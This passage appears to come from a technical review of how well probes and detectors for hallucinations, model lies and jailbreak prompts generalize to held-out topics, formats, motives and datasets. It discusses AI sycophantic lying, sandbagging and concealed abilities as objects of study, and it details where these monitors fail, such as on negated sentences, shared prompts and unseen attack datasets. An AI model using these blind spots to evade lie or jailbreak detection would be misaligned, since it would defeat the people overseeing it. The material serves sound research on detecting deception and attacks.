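Differences in labeling could explain part of the drop. People annotated RAGTruth, whereas a language model labeled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. But labeling differences can't explain the results within RAGTruth, where linear probes trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the other two. Those probes scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on their own tasks, so their scores had little room to fall.

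ReDeEP also depends on settings that its users tune. On Dolly, another collection of document-based answers, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth. The drop was much smaller on RAGTruth, from 0.75 with settings tuned on RAGTruth to 0.72 with settings tuned on Dolly. This smaller drop fits the explanation from error rates, because ReDeEP can still benefit from the difference between tasks whichever settings are used.

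Dubanowska and colleagues expect that detectors might do better than chance on new data with new methods or a narrower definition of hallucination. They do not conclude that a general detector is impossible.

### When the wording gives away the label

In some benchmarks, a detector can identify hallucinated answers from their wording. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six collections, four of which put both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. As a control, it included a baseline that compares the wording of the hallucinated and reference answers without access to the model's activations. The baseline's AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal collection, 0.71 on a medical one and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. *PARALLAX* split every collection at random, so the same wording cues appear in the training and test sets.

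They attribute a detector's score to the wording if it is within 0.05 of this baseline. A score that close is a useful warning but not proof, since two methods can have the same AUROC and rely on different cues. The baseline also uses reference answers, which nobody has in deployment.

Rerunning one detector provides more persuasive evidence. DRIFT, the researchers' own probe, uses changes in activations between the upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own, losing most of its advantage over guessing even though the questions came from the same source. A split by question or topic would not have revealed this drop if the same cues appeared throughout the ready-made answers.

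Two of the probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA, did better on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several domains that Hussain and Kantarcioglu class as free of this problem. Both reached about 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, and each averaged 0.88 across twelve language models. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the text baseline, which measures how much of this the wording could explain. The baseline is about 0.50 in one place and 0.77 in another, and the advantage reported for DRIFT matches the second figure. With a baseline of 0.77, the lead is 14 points, which is still substantial but much less impressive than a 41-point lead over guessing.

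In the same paper, SAPLMA scored only 0.46 on 500 answers from RAGTruth, which seems to conflict with the pooled AUROC of 0.75 that Dubanowska and colleagues measured on that dataset. The two studies used different language models to read the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also describe their sample as covering news and question answering. If it left out data-to-text, SAPLMA would have lost the easiest way to score well.

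### Detectors that do transfer

The phrase-deletion detector has the best evidence of working on new subjects. Tong and colleagues trained it on ScientistQA, fixed all its settings, and then tested it on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Its AUROC was 0.931 with Llama-3.1-8B, 0.850 with Mistral-7B and 0.848 with Qwen2.5-7B. On the new subjects with Llama, the activation probe scored 0.753 and SAPLMA scored 0.612.

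The detector's scores varied somewhat around the averages. With Qwen, it scored 0.911 on buildings but 0.724 on musicians. The new questions also followed the ScientistQA format, with two named candidates, and the test included only questions for which the model knew both. The result is therefore good evidence of how the detector performs on new subjects in a familiar format, but little evidence of how it performs on open-ended answers or on questions that other people wrote.

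LOTUS also transferred from one language model to another. A detector trained on Qwen's activations does not work directly on Llama's, because the two models represent information differently. Sharma and colleagues ran the same answers through both models and used the resulting pairs of activations, without any hallucination labels, to learn a mapping between the models' representations. With the mapping, a detector trained on one model scored 1.8 to 6.0 points lower on the second model than a detector trained on the second model itself. Without the mapping, AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64. The questions came from the same datasets, so this experiment does not test transfer to new sources of questions.

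How well DRIFT transferred depended on which datasets it was trained and tested on. A version trained on HaluEval scored 0.725 on HaluBench, well above chance. But a version trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five datasets in the same experiment.

Larger comparisons also find that no detector is best everywhere. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including summaries, code and calls to outside tools, and generated and labeled the answers the same way throughout. Which detectors worked depended on both the task and the language model. Access to activations raised the highest scores detectors could reach, but it did not reliably improve detection.

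Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score reflects both the detector and the benchmark, because benchmarks differ in their definition of hallucination and in how their examples were obtained. Anyone who claims that a detector generalizes should therefore say what was new in the test, such as the people, the subject, the language model or the source of the labels.

### When a random split is the right choice

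A random split is harmless when the examples don't fall into groups. Tong and colleagues grouped ScientistQA by person but split TriviaQA at random, because each TriviaQA question had its own source and appeared once. Grouping by source would have produced the same kind of split.

Splitting by answer can be the right test even when each question has many answers. Suppose a bank's chatbot handles the same 200 questions every day and words its answers differently each time. A detector that has learned which questions the chatbot tends to get wrong can keep using that knowledge. Splitting by question becomes the right test only once the bank adds new questions. With either split, answers to the same question are not independent, so the error bars need correcting.

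A pooled score can also be appropriate if the detector will be used on the same mixture of tasks as the test set, with the same error rates. If four in five data-to-text answers contain an error, it makes sense to send them to a human reviewer first. But the operator can do that without a detector, so the detector has to beat a rule based only on the task. On RAGTruth with Llama-2-7B, the two versions of ReDeEP beat that rule by about two and three points.

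## Topic splits and lie detectors

Researchers who train probes to detect lies often hold out whole topics, so that a probe trained on sentences about cities and animals is tested on sentences about chemical elements. This prevents the probe from relying on memorized facts. But if the sentences on every topic share the same grammar, prompt or reason for lying, the probe can still rely on any of these. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers varied these features one after another, and several of the tests overturned an earlier conclusion.

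### Training a truth probe

To train a truth probe, researchers collect sentences that they know to be true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India," and run each one through a language model. They record the activations at a chosen layer, usually at the last token, as a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products, and classifies the sentence as true if the total exceeds a threshold. Logistic regression finds the weights that make the correct labels most probable. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the false sentences from those of the true ones and uses the difference as the weights. Either way, the weights define a direction in activation space, called a truth direction, along which true sentences tend to score higher than false ones.

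A truth probe can serve as a lie detector if its output reflects what the model represents as true, since an honest mistake would then score as true and a lie as false. Some researchers instead train probes directly on honest and deceptive answers. In both cases, training rewards the probe only for separating the two groups of examples, whatever feature it uses. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, which limits the lie detector approach no matter which split is used.

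### Held-out topics and negated sentences

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network that classifies sentences as true or false from the activations of one layer of a language model. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six, reasoning that it would have to extract the model's own belief. Average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B, where guessing gives about 50%. These figures are slightly too high because they come from whichever of five layers scored best on the test topics. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% when it used BERT, an older and smaller language model, so simple cues in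 the wording probably explain little of the result.

However, the topics had a lot in common. For five of them, Azaria and Mitchell filled in sentence patterns from tables. One row gave "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1," and they made it false by swapping in a value from another row. Nearly all the sentences were short and affirmative. On 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B generated, the probe's accuracy was at most 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell chose a new threshold using some of those sentences.

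Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe on a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and tested it on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" in place of "The earth orbits the sun." With the last layer's activations, accuracy on scientific facts, a topic absent from training, fell from 83% on the original sentences to 41% on the negated ones. Across two topics and three layers, five of the six results on negated sentences were worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would be wrong on a negated sentence whenever it was right on the original, so its accuracy would be about 17%. The rebuilt probe's 41% was between that and the accuracy of guessing.

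Levinstein and Herrmann then trained new probes on all the affirmative sentences, including the un-negated versions of the test sentences, plus 550 negated sentences about companies. Accuracy on negated scientific facts was still only 53% to 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that coincides with truth in the training data, and listed candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed." A topic split cannot rule out these features, because they match the labels in every topic.

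They also doubted that better data could rule them all out. People can only label sentences whose truth they already know, so any training set will favor claims that are uncontroversial and easy to check. A lie detector would be most useful on the claims missing from that set.

The rebuilt probe scored highest, at 97%, on a dataset about capitals. Levinstein and Herrmann note that this dataset overlaps heavily with the cities dataset, which was in the training data. Datasets with different names can therefore cover the same topic.

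They found a similar failure in contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation confident probabilities that add up to one. A probe can do this by recognizing negation instead of truth. The probe trained on the last layer's activations gave affirmative sentences an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, and it was 55% accurate at telling true sentences from false ones.

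### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated sentences with two directions. They approximated the activations for a sentence as

activations ≈ *M* + *τG* + *τpP*

*M* is the average for the dataset. *τ* is +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. *G* is a general truth direction, which points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. *P* points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

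In affirmative sentences, truth adds *G* + *P* and falsehood subtracts it, so a probe trained only on these learns the direction *G* + *P*. In negated sentences, truth adds *G* − *P*. Along the direction that the probe has learned, this contributes

(*G* + *P*) · (*G* − *P*) = |*G*|² − |*P*|²

If *G* and *P* are equally long, their contributions cancel and the probe performs at chance on negated sentences. If *P* is longer, the probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones. The model can therefore have a general truth direction even when a probe trained on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones.

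Bürger and colleagues estimated *G* and *P* from affirmative and negated sentences on all topics but one, then tested on the remaining topic. *G* separated true from false in both kinds of sentence, while classifications based on *P* were almost perfectly reversed on negated ones. The test centered each dataset on its own average, which requires a whole batch of test sentences, so they had to find a threshold separately for the finished classifier. That classifier was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies the model told in more realistic situations.

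Bürger and colleagues' classifier did about as well as logistic regression on new topics but much better on new types of statement and on the realistic lies, so testing only on new topics would have missed its advantage. Its success with negated sentences doesn't explain exactly why Levinstein and Herrmann's extra training did so little, because Bürger and colleagues not only included negated sentences on every training topic but also used a different language model, an earlier layer and a linear method.

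### From TruthfulQA to forty datasets

Most of these experiments used short statements that researchers had written. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on answers from TruthfulQA, as several earlier studies had, and tested them on eight other datasets, including trivia questions, news summaries and story endings. With Llama-2-7B-chat, logistic regression was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA and 54% accurate on the other datasets, which is close to guessing.

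Asking the model whether each answer was correct scored about 63% on both tests. The probe beat this simple method by 19 points on TruthfulQA but lost to it by nine on the other test. A developer who tested only on TruthfulQA would have chosen the probe, even for uses where asking the model works better.

Liu and colleagues next trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which came from three other kinds. Average accuracy was 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of averages, compared with 65% for asking the model. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800, so the variety of datasets mattered more than their size. The best probe beat the better of two simple baselines by 13 points with Mistral-7B but by only one point with Llama-2-13B-chat.

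Training on more varied data restored much of the lost accuracy, but including other examples from the test datasets still helped. With those examples, logistic regression reached 79% accuracy, seven points above the difference-of-averages method. On new kinds of task, it was one point below that method.

Some of the 70% may come from the wording of the answers. Liu and colleagues usually had GPT-4 write wrong answers for datasets that had none, so wrong answers could differ in style from correct ones in the same way across tasks. After fine-tuning on one set of news summaries, the language model distinguished correct summaries from wrong ones 99% of the time, which is suspiciously high if it had to check the facts.

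### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

By 2026, published studies had found that some probes transferred well and others did not. Ying and colleagues tried to reconcile these results with the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, which holds that a model has some truth directions that work in nearly every domain, others that work in only one, and many in between.

The study tested five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and ethical, where a true statement describes acceptable behavior. Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 claims for each of the first four kinds, half true and half false. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

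Two further datasets contained lies. For sycophantic lies, the language model first answered a science question without any context. The researchers then asked again, adding an invented biography of an expert user who favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to that answer as a lie. They paired each lie with a control that had the same biography and question, but in which the user favored a different answer and the model kept its original one, so a probe could not identify the lies from the biography or the question alone.

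The other dataset contained what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lies: true statements made after a prompt to pretend to be dishonest.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains, it did about as well on each domain as the best probe for that domain.

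Probes trained on factual and other non-ethical kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies better in the base version of Llama-70B (AUROC 0.74) than in the chat version (0.62). The chat version has gone through post-training, which turns a raw language model into a chatbot, so a result on a base model may not carry over to the chatbot that people use.

### What failed transfer proves

Levinstein and Herrmann took their probes' failure on negated sentences as evidence that the probes had not found a representation of truth. Ying and colleagues object to a stronger inference, that if a probe fails, no general truth direction exists. A probe trained on one domain may combine a general direction with features of that domain, as in the formula with *G* and *P*, and those features can worsen its performance in other domains. The two positions are compatible, since a general direction can exist even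 if a particular probe has missed it.

The probe trained on all domains shows that one direction can separate true from false in each of them. It doesn't show that such a probe would work on a new kind of lie, because its training data included examples of every domain in the test. It also doesn't show that the domains share a representation. If truth moved the activations along one direction for factual statements and along an unrelated direction for sycophancy, the sum of the two directions would separate both datasets even though the model represented the two cases separately.

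Ying and colleagues found several directions in a model's activations that each worked across all domains. After removing these, they found others that worked well in one domain and close to chance in the rest, which supports the claim that directions differ in how widely they apply. But when they added directions to a smaller model's activations to change its answers, most domain-specific directions made it slightly favor correct answers, while the general one had the opposite effect. They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, useful for monitoring but not for changing what the model does.

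They also found that the similarity between two probes' directions, adjusted for how the test activations vary, almost perfectly predicted how well one probe worked on the other's domain (R² = 0.98). This helps explain failed transfer, but developers can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie before they have labeled examples of it. The calculation requires a second probe trained on such examples, and developers who have them could measure transfer directly.

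Anyone who wants to use a probe needs to know whether the available training data produce a direction that works on unseen domains. Liu and colleagues' test on new kinds of task is better evidence about this than the joint probe, even though accuracy on that test was much lower.

### Role-play with the same prompt for truth and lies

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether probes detect falsehoods from a model that is playing a character. Their 15 characters include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. Three language models answered about 100 questions per character, once as the character and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only questions on which the assistant was right and the character wrong, which left 8,916 answers.

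If each answer stays with its original prompt, a probe can infer the label from the prompt alone, because every false answer follows an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore also inserted both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so that the probe had to distinguish the answers themselves. They call this shared-persona prefill.

The evaluation covered eight existing probes. One of them, Did-You-Lie from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), reads the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it has just lied. Others were trained on factual statements in chat format, on honest and dishonest instructions, or on DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts.

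Three further test sets each set truth against something that often accompanies it in training data:

- **Likelihood:** the prompt includes examples in which a scoring rule rewards wrong answers, which makes a wrong answer more probable than the right one.
- **Persona belief:** the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt doesn't tell the model to express that belief.
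- **Compliance:** the wrong answer follows a formatting instruction and the right one breaks it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gives either "[11]" or "(13)".

The table gives each probe's AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
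| Honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, Did-You-Lie performed as well as the DolusChat probe. With a shared prompt, it ranked most false answers above the true ones, while the DolusChat probe's results barely changed. The two older probes in the table that still worked with a shared prompt were both trained on true and false answers to the same prompts, while the two that failed were trained on data in which the prompt differed between honest and dishonest answers.

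Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on affirmative and negated statements and on questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that telling the truth no longer meant obeying the prompt, as it usually does. They designed this training data to remove those confounders, so, as they acknowledge, the perfect scores on the three extra tests are unsurprising. The shared-persona score is stronger evidence because the characters were new to the probe. But as in the training questions, the true answer was the less likely one and went against the prompt.

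The three confounders do not fully explain the failures. The DolusChat probe had the lowest compliance score in the table, yet did well with a shared persona, where the true answer also goes against the prompt. With another model, Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 with a shared persona.

### Whose beliefs define a lie?

These results depend on a contestable definition of lying. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says the earth is flat, even though the statement fits the character. They chose this definition because false information can harm users regardless of why the model produced it.

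On another view, a statement is a lie if it contradicts the character's beliefs. The flat-earther would then be sincere, and the inserted statement that the earth is round would be the lie. With a shared persona, this would reverse the labels and turn an AUROC of *x* into 1 − *x*, so Did-You-Lie would rise from 0.328 to 0.672 and the new probe would fall from 0.976 to 0.024. With the original prompts, there would be no lies to detect, because the assistant and the characters all state their own beliefs.

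Ying and colleagues chose nearly the opposite labels for their expectation-inverted lies. If they had reversed those labels in training, the probe's AUROC on ordinary statements would have been about 0.72 instead of 0.28.

The default assistant's beliefs are a sensible standard for a monitor that protects users from false information. They are a worse standard for a monitor meant to find intentional deception, because the monitor would then flag novelists' characters along with real attempts to mislead. The new probe did worst on fictional characters, whose answers are also the hardest to justify calling lies.

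### Perfect transfer with a single template

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) gives an example of a topic split that a probe can pass for the wrong reason. Nyoma collected honest answers and lies from Qwen2.5-1.5B about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.0 on each of the other two.

Every lie, however, came after a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came after a short direct question. A rule that only detected the fiction game would also have scored 1.0 on every subject, without using any information about deception. Nyoma recognizes this and calls for a test with a different format.

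The paper goes on to report a test across formats, though it still lists such a test as future work. In the second format, a bluffing game, the model had to make the user believe something false. Nyoma trained probes on one format and tested them on the other, using a representation that allows comparisons between language models. Within the same model family, the average AUROC across formats was 0.873. Between families, it was 0.933 with the same format and 0.821 with a different one. The probes had therefore learned something beyond a single template, but their perfect scores on new subjects overstated how well they would detect lies in another format.

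The prompts for lies were longer, so as another control Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. A probe trained on English lies still had an AUROC of 1.0 on lies in four other languages. Probes also still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer involving a third model, Phi-3, failed or reversed. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so it is unclear whether the earlier result depended on length or the filler caused the failure. Matching the lengths also does not remove the words about a fiction game.

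### New motives for lying

In both of Nyoma's formats, the model is told to deceive someone. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) also varied the reason for lying. They gathered about 200,000 examples from 12 settings, in which models agreed with mistaken users, concealed abilities, gave false explanations of their own reasoning, or contradicted known facts under pressure. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to detect whether a transcript contained a lie, training on half the lie types and testing on the other half.

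Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies used in training. AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new types, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Detectors trained on other types almost never caught sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. But a detector trained on models that denied being able to make text drawings also worked on models that pretended to be bad at chess. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

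Combining more datasets did not help, although it had helped in Liu and colleagues' study. Their datasets mostly concerned factual correctness, so they varied in task but not in motive. Hopkins and colleagues' labels are also less certain. About a quarter changed when GPT-5 reviewed them, and some apparent lies may have been confusion or an answer that changed by chance. Label errors cannot easily explain the whole gap, though, because the score on familiar types was 0.95.

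Cooney tested detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. A language model that read the reasoning text did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Part of its advantage came from how Cooney verified the hidden beliefs, which favored beliefs readable in that text.

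### Building a stricter topic split

A topic split for a lie detector should also vary sentence form, prompt format and motive. One way is to write each fact in several forms. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025), for example, takes affirmative and negated statements on six topics and builds conversations in which an assistant tells the truth or lies about them. All versions of a fact should go on the same side of the split, or the probe could recognize a fact from training in a new format.

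The probe could then train on four topics, with affirmative and negated sentences, two prompt formats and two motives. The other two topics supply all the test examples:

| Test on new topics | What else is new | A failure that it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar form, format and motive | Nothing | The probe relies on the training topics |
| New sentence form | "Either … or" sentences | The probe relies on grammar, as SAPLMA did |
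| New prompt format | A bluffing game after training on role-play | The probe relies on a template, as Nyoma's might have |
| New motive | Agreement with a mistaken user | The probe detects only some reasons for lying |
| New form, format and motive | All three | The probe copes with each change alone but not with all of them |

The split gap for each change is the AUROC in the first row minus the AUROC in the row for that change. Researchers should rotate which topics, formats and motives they hold out, because one bluffing game is a small sample of possible formats. They should choose layers and thresholds using a further held-out part of the training data.

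Researchers should include both honest answers and lies for each format and motive, ideally after identical prompts. When they insert an answer that the model would not have given, as in the shared-persona test, they should also report results on the model's own answers, because the probe may otherwise be detecting that an answer is unlikely, not that it is false. They should also confirm that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, and decide before testing whether a character's sincere falsehoods count as lies.

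Not every model tells every kind of lie, so some combinations of model and lie type will be missing. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes on three held-out types of lie from the Liars' Bench benchmark. There is data for all three types from Llama, for one from Gemma, and for the other two from each of Mistral and Qwen. Averages for Gemma and Mistral would therefore come from entirely different tests.

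It is useful to compare a probe with two simpler methods. A classifier that sees only the prompt shows how much the format reveals, and asking a language model whether the answer is a lie shows whether the probe is worth using. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiments, the large model Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked. The results should include a separate AUROC for each form, format and motive, because an average can be misleading. Did-You-Lie's scores with original and shared prompts average 0.61, which looks like a weak detector, but with shared prompts it tended to score lies as more truthful than true answers.

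## Holding out whole datasets or attack types in jailbreak detection

Developers of jailbreak detectors usually build their training data by combining public datasets made for different purposes, such as collections of harmful requests, ordinary questions, and emails with planted instructions. A detector can often tell which dataset a prompt came from by its format, and in many cases that is enough to predict the label. Holding out a whole dataset removes this clue, while holding out a whole attack type tests whether the detector can catch a kind of attack that its developers had no examples of.

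### How the source gives away the label

Fomin, of the security firm Zenity, combined 18 public datasets into a benchmark of about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them attacks. One dataset, Mosscap, consists of about 10,000 attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, all with the same instructions telling the chatbot to keep it secret. A detector that recognizes these instructions can classify every prompt in Mosscap correctly without using anything the user wrote.

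Recognizing which dataset a prompt came from could be enough to produce a high score. Suppose a rule identifies each prompt's dataset and scores the prompt by the share of attacks in that dataset. Datasets that contain only attacks supply 47% of the attacks, and datasets that contain only harmless prompts supply 73% of the harmless prompts. If we pair every attack with every harmless prompt, 86% of the pairs include at least one prompt from these datasets, and the rule orders all of those pairs correctly. It also gets about four-fifths of the other pairs right, counting ties as half, because some mixed datasets contain far more attacks than others. The rule can't tell an attack from a harmless prompt in the same dataset, but its AUROC would still be about 0.97, only slightly below the 0.996 that Fomin's probe scored under cross-validation.

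### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin merged two datasets that share the password instructions, which left 17 datasets, and held out each in turn while training a probe on the other 16. The table gives the AUROC over all prompts for four language models.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
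| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For the smallest model, the two scores imply a gap of 16.9 points, a difference too large to come from rounding. For every model except Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin also chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on held-out datasets. This choice favors the stricter score, so the true gaps are probably a little larger.

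However, the pooled AUROC mixes scores from 17 separately trained probes, so part of the gap may come from differences in the probes' score scales.

Results for individual datasets avoid that problem. Six of the datasets come with an official test set, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a familiar dataset with accuracy when the whole dataset was held out:

| Dataset | Familiar dataset | Dataset held out | Gap (points) |
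|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (half attacks) | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap (all attacks) | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire (40% attacks) | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron (all harmless) | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset (37% attacks) | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard (30% attacks) | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, and six datasets give only a rough idea of the average gap, but they do show that the gap varies. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron's office emails when Enron was in the training data and 17.4% when it was held out, probably because many of the remaining training emails contain attacks. Holding out SafeGuard barely reduced the probe's performance on it, so an unfamiliar dataset isn't always difficult.

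All these accuracies use a threshold of 0.5, but the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the held-out dataset. A better threshold would have helped very little on jayavibhav, but it would have removed some of the errors on other datasets.

The gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out results still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a substantial share of both labels, so datasets with only one label don't explain all of it either.

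Results on InjecAgent, which contains attacks hidden in the responses of an agent's tools, depended heavily on the language model. With InjecAgent held out, the probe detected 98.9% of its attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and 0% on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama-3.3-70B, it detected 29% or 65%, depending on the layer. Even the 98.9% is hard to interpret, because InjecAgent contains no harmless prompts and a probe that flagged every prompt containing a tool response would score 100%.

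Holding out datasets also changes how the probe compares with guard models. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught about 20% of jailbreaks and 20% of indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in material the model processes. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 49% and 37%. At a false positive rate of 3%, the probe caught 60% of indirect injections and LlamaGuard caught 27%. If Meta trained its guard models on any of these datasets, the comparison favors the guard models.

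### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from using the model's activations. Guessing would be right about 6% of the time. The classifier was 89% accurate on the activations that the probe uses. It was 97% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts activations into a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A detector could therefore use information about a prompt's source, but these results don't show that it does.

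Fomin therefore measured how much each feature's weight in the detector depends on a single dataset. Let *wⱼ* be the weight of feature *j* when the detector trains on everything, and *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

*rⱼ* = the smallest value of *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *wⱼ* over all datasets *i*

A retention near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is removed. One feature that fired far more often on attacks than on harmless prompts kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was removed. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts by this definition on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The count on Llama ranges from 7 with a cutoff of 0.3 to 28 with a cutoff of 0.7.

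Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to attacks. A feature that truly detects password extraction would also lose its weight if the only large collection of such attacks were removed, and Mosscap accounts for more of the apparent shortcuts than any other dataset.

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features from the Llama detector, its average AUROC on datasets with both labels fell from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features evidently made up for the loss, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

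Seven attempts to improve performance on held-out datasets also failed:

| Intervention | Change in overall score (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalize activations that reveal the dataset | +0.4, unstable between runs |
| Remove the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder adjustment | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
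| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Remove the 22 shortcut features on Gemma | +0.7 |

Fomin did not tune these methods exhaustively, so better versions may exist. The second row is the most informative, because removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points. Removing the directions that predict the dataset raised detection on LLMail, a set of email attacks, by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. The information that identifies a dataset seems to overlap with the information that identifies its attacks, as one would expect when a dataset contains only one kind of attack.

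### *False Sense of Security*

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argued that probes recognize how people phrase harmful requests rather than the harm itself. They trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one harmful one. On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8% for all seven language models. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two harmful datasets that the probes had not been trained on, they flagged between 0% and 43% of the prompts. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 99.4% accuracy on the held-out prompts but flagged only 0.4% of AdvBench.

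These tests used a fixed threshold, so the probes might still have ranked the harmful prompts above most harmless ones. If so, a lower threshold would help.

The narrow training data also matters. Fomin's Llama-3.1-8B probe, trained on 16 datasets, flagged 91% of AdvBench when AdvBench was held out. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same language model flagged 15% or 42%, depending on the harmful dataset used for training. On HarmBench, Fomin's probe flagged 43%, and theirs flagged 8% or 29%.

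Wang and colleagues then ran three experiments to find out what the probes had learned. First, they trained a simple classifier that counts only words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on familiar datasets, usually above 95%. Wording alone is therefore enough for a high score on a random split, though this doesn't show that the probes rely on wording.

The second experiment is better evidence. It used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous parts of harmful prompts with innocuous words while keeping the sentence structure, so a request for instructions to make a weapon might become one about bread. The probes recognized only 8% to 37% of these edited prompts as harmless. When GPT-4o then rephrased the edited prompts, the probes recognized 83% to 100% of them as harmless.

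Finally, they tested the probes on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of them.

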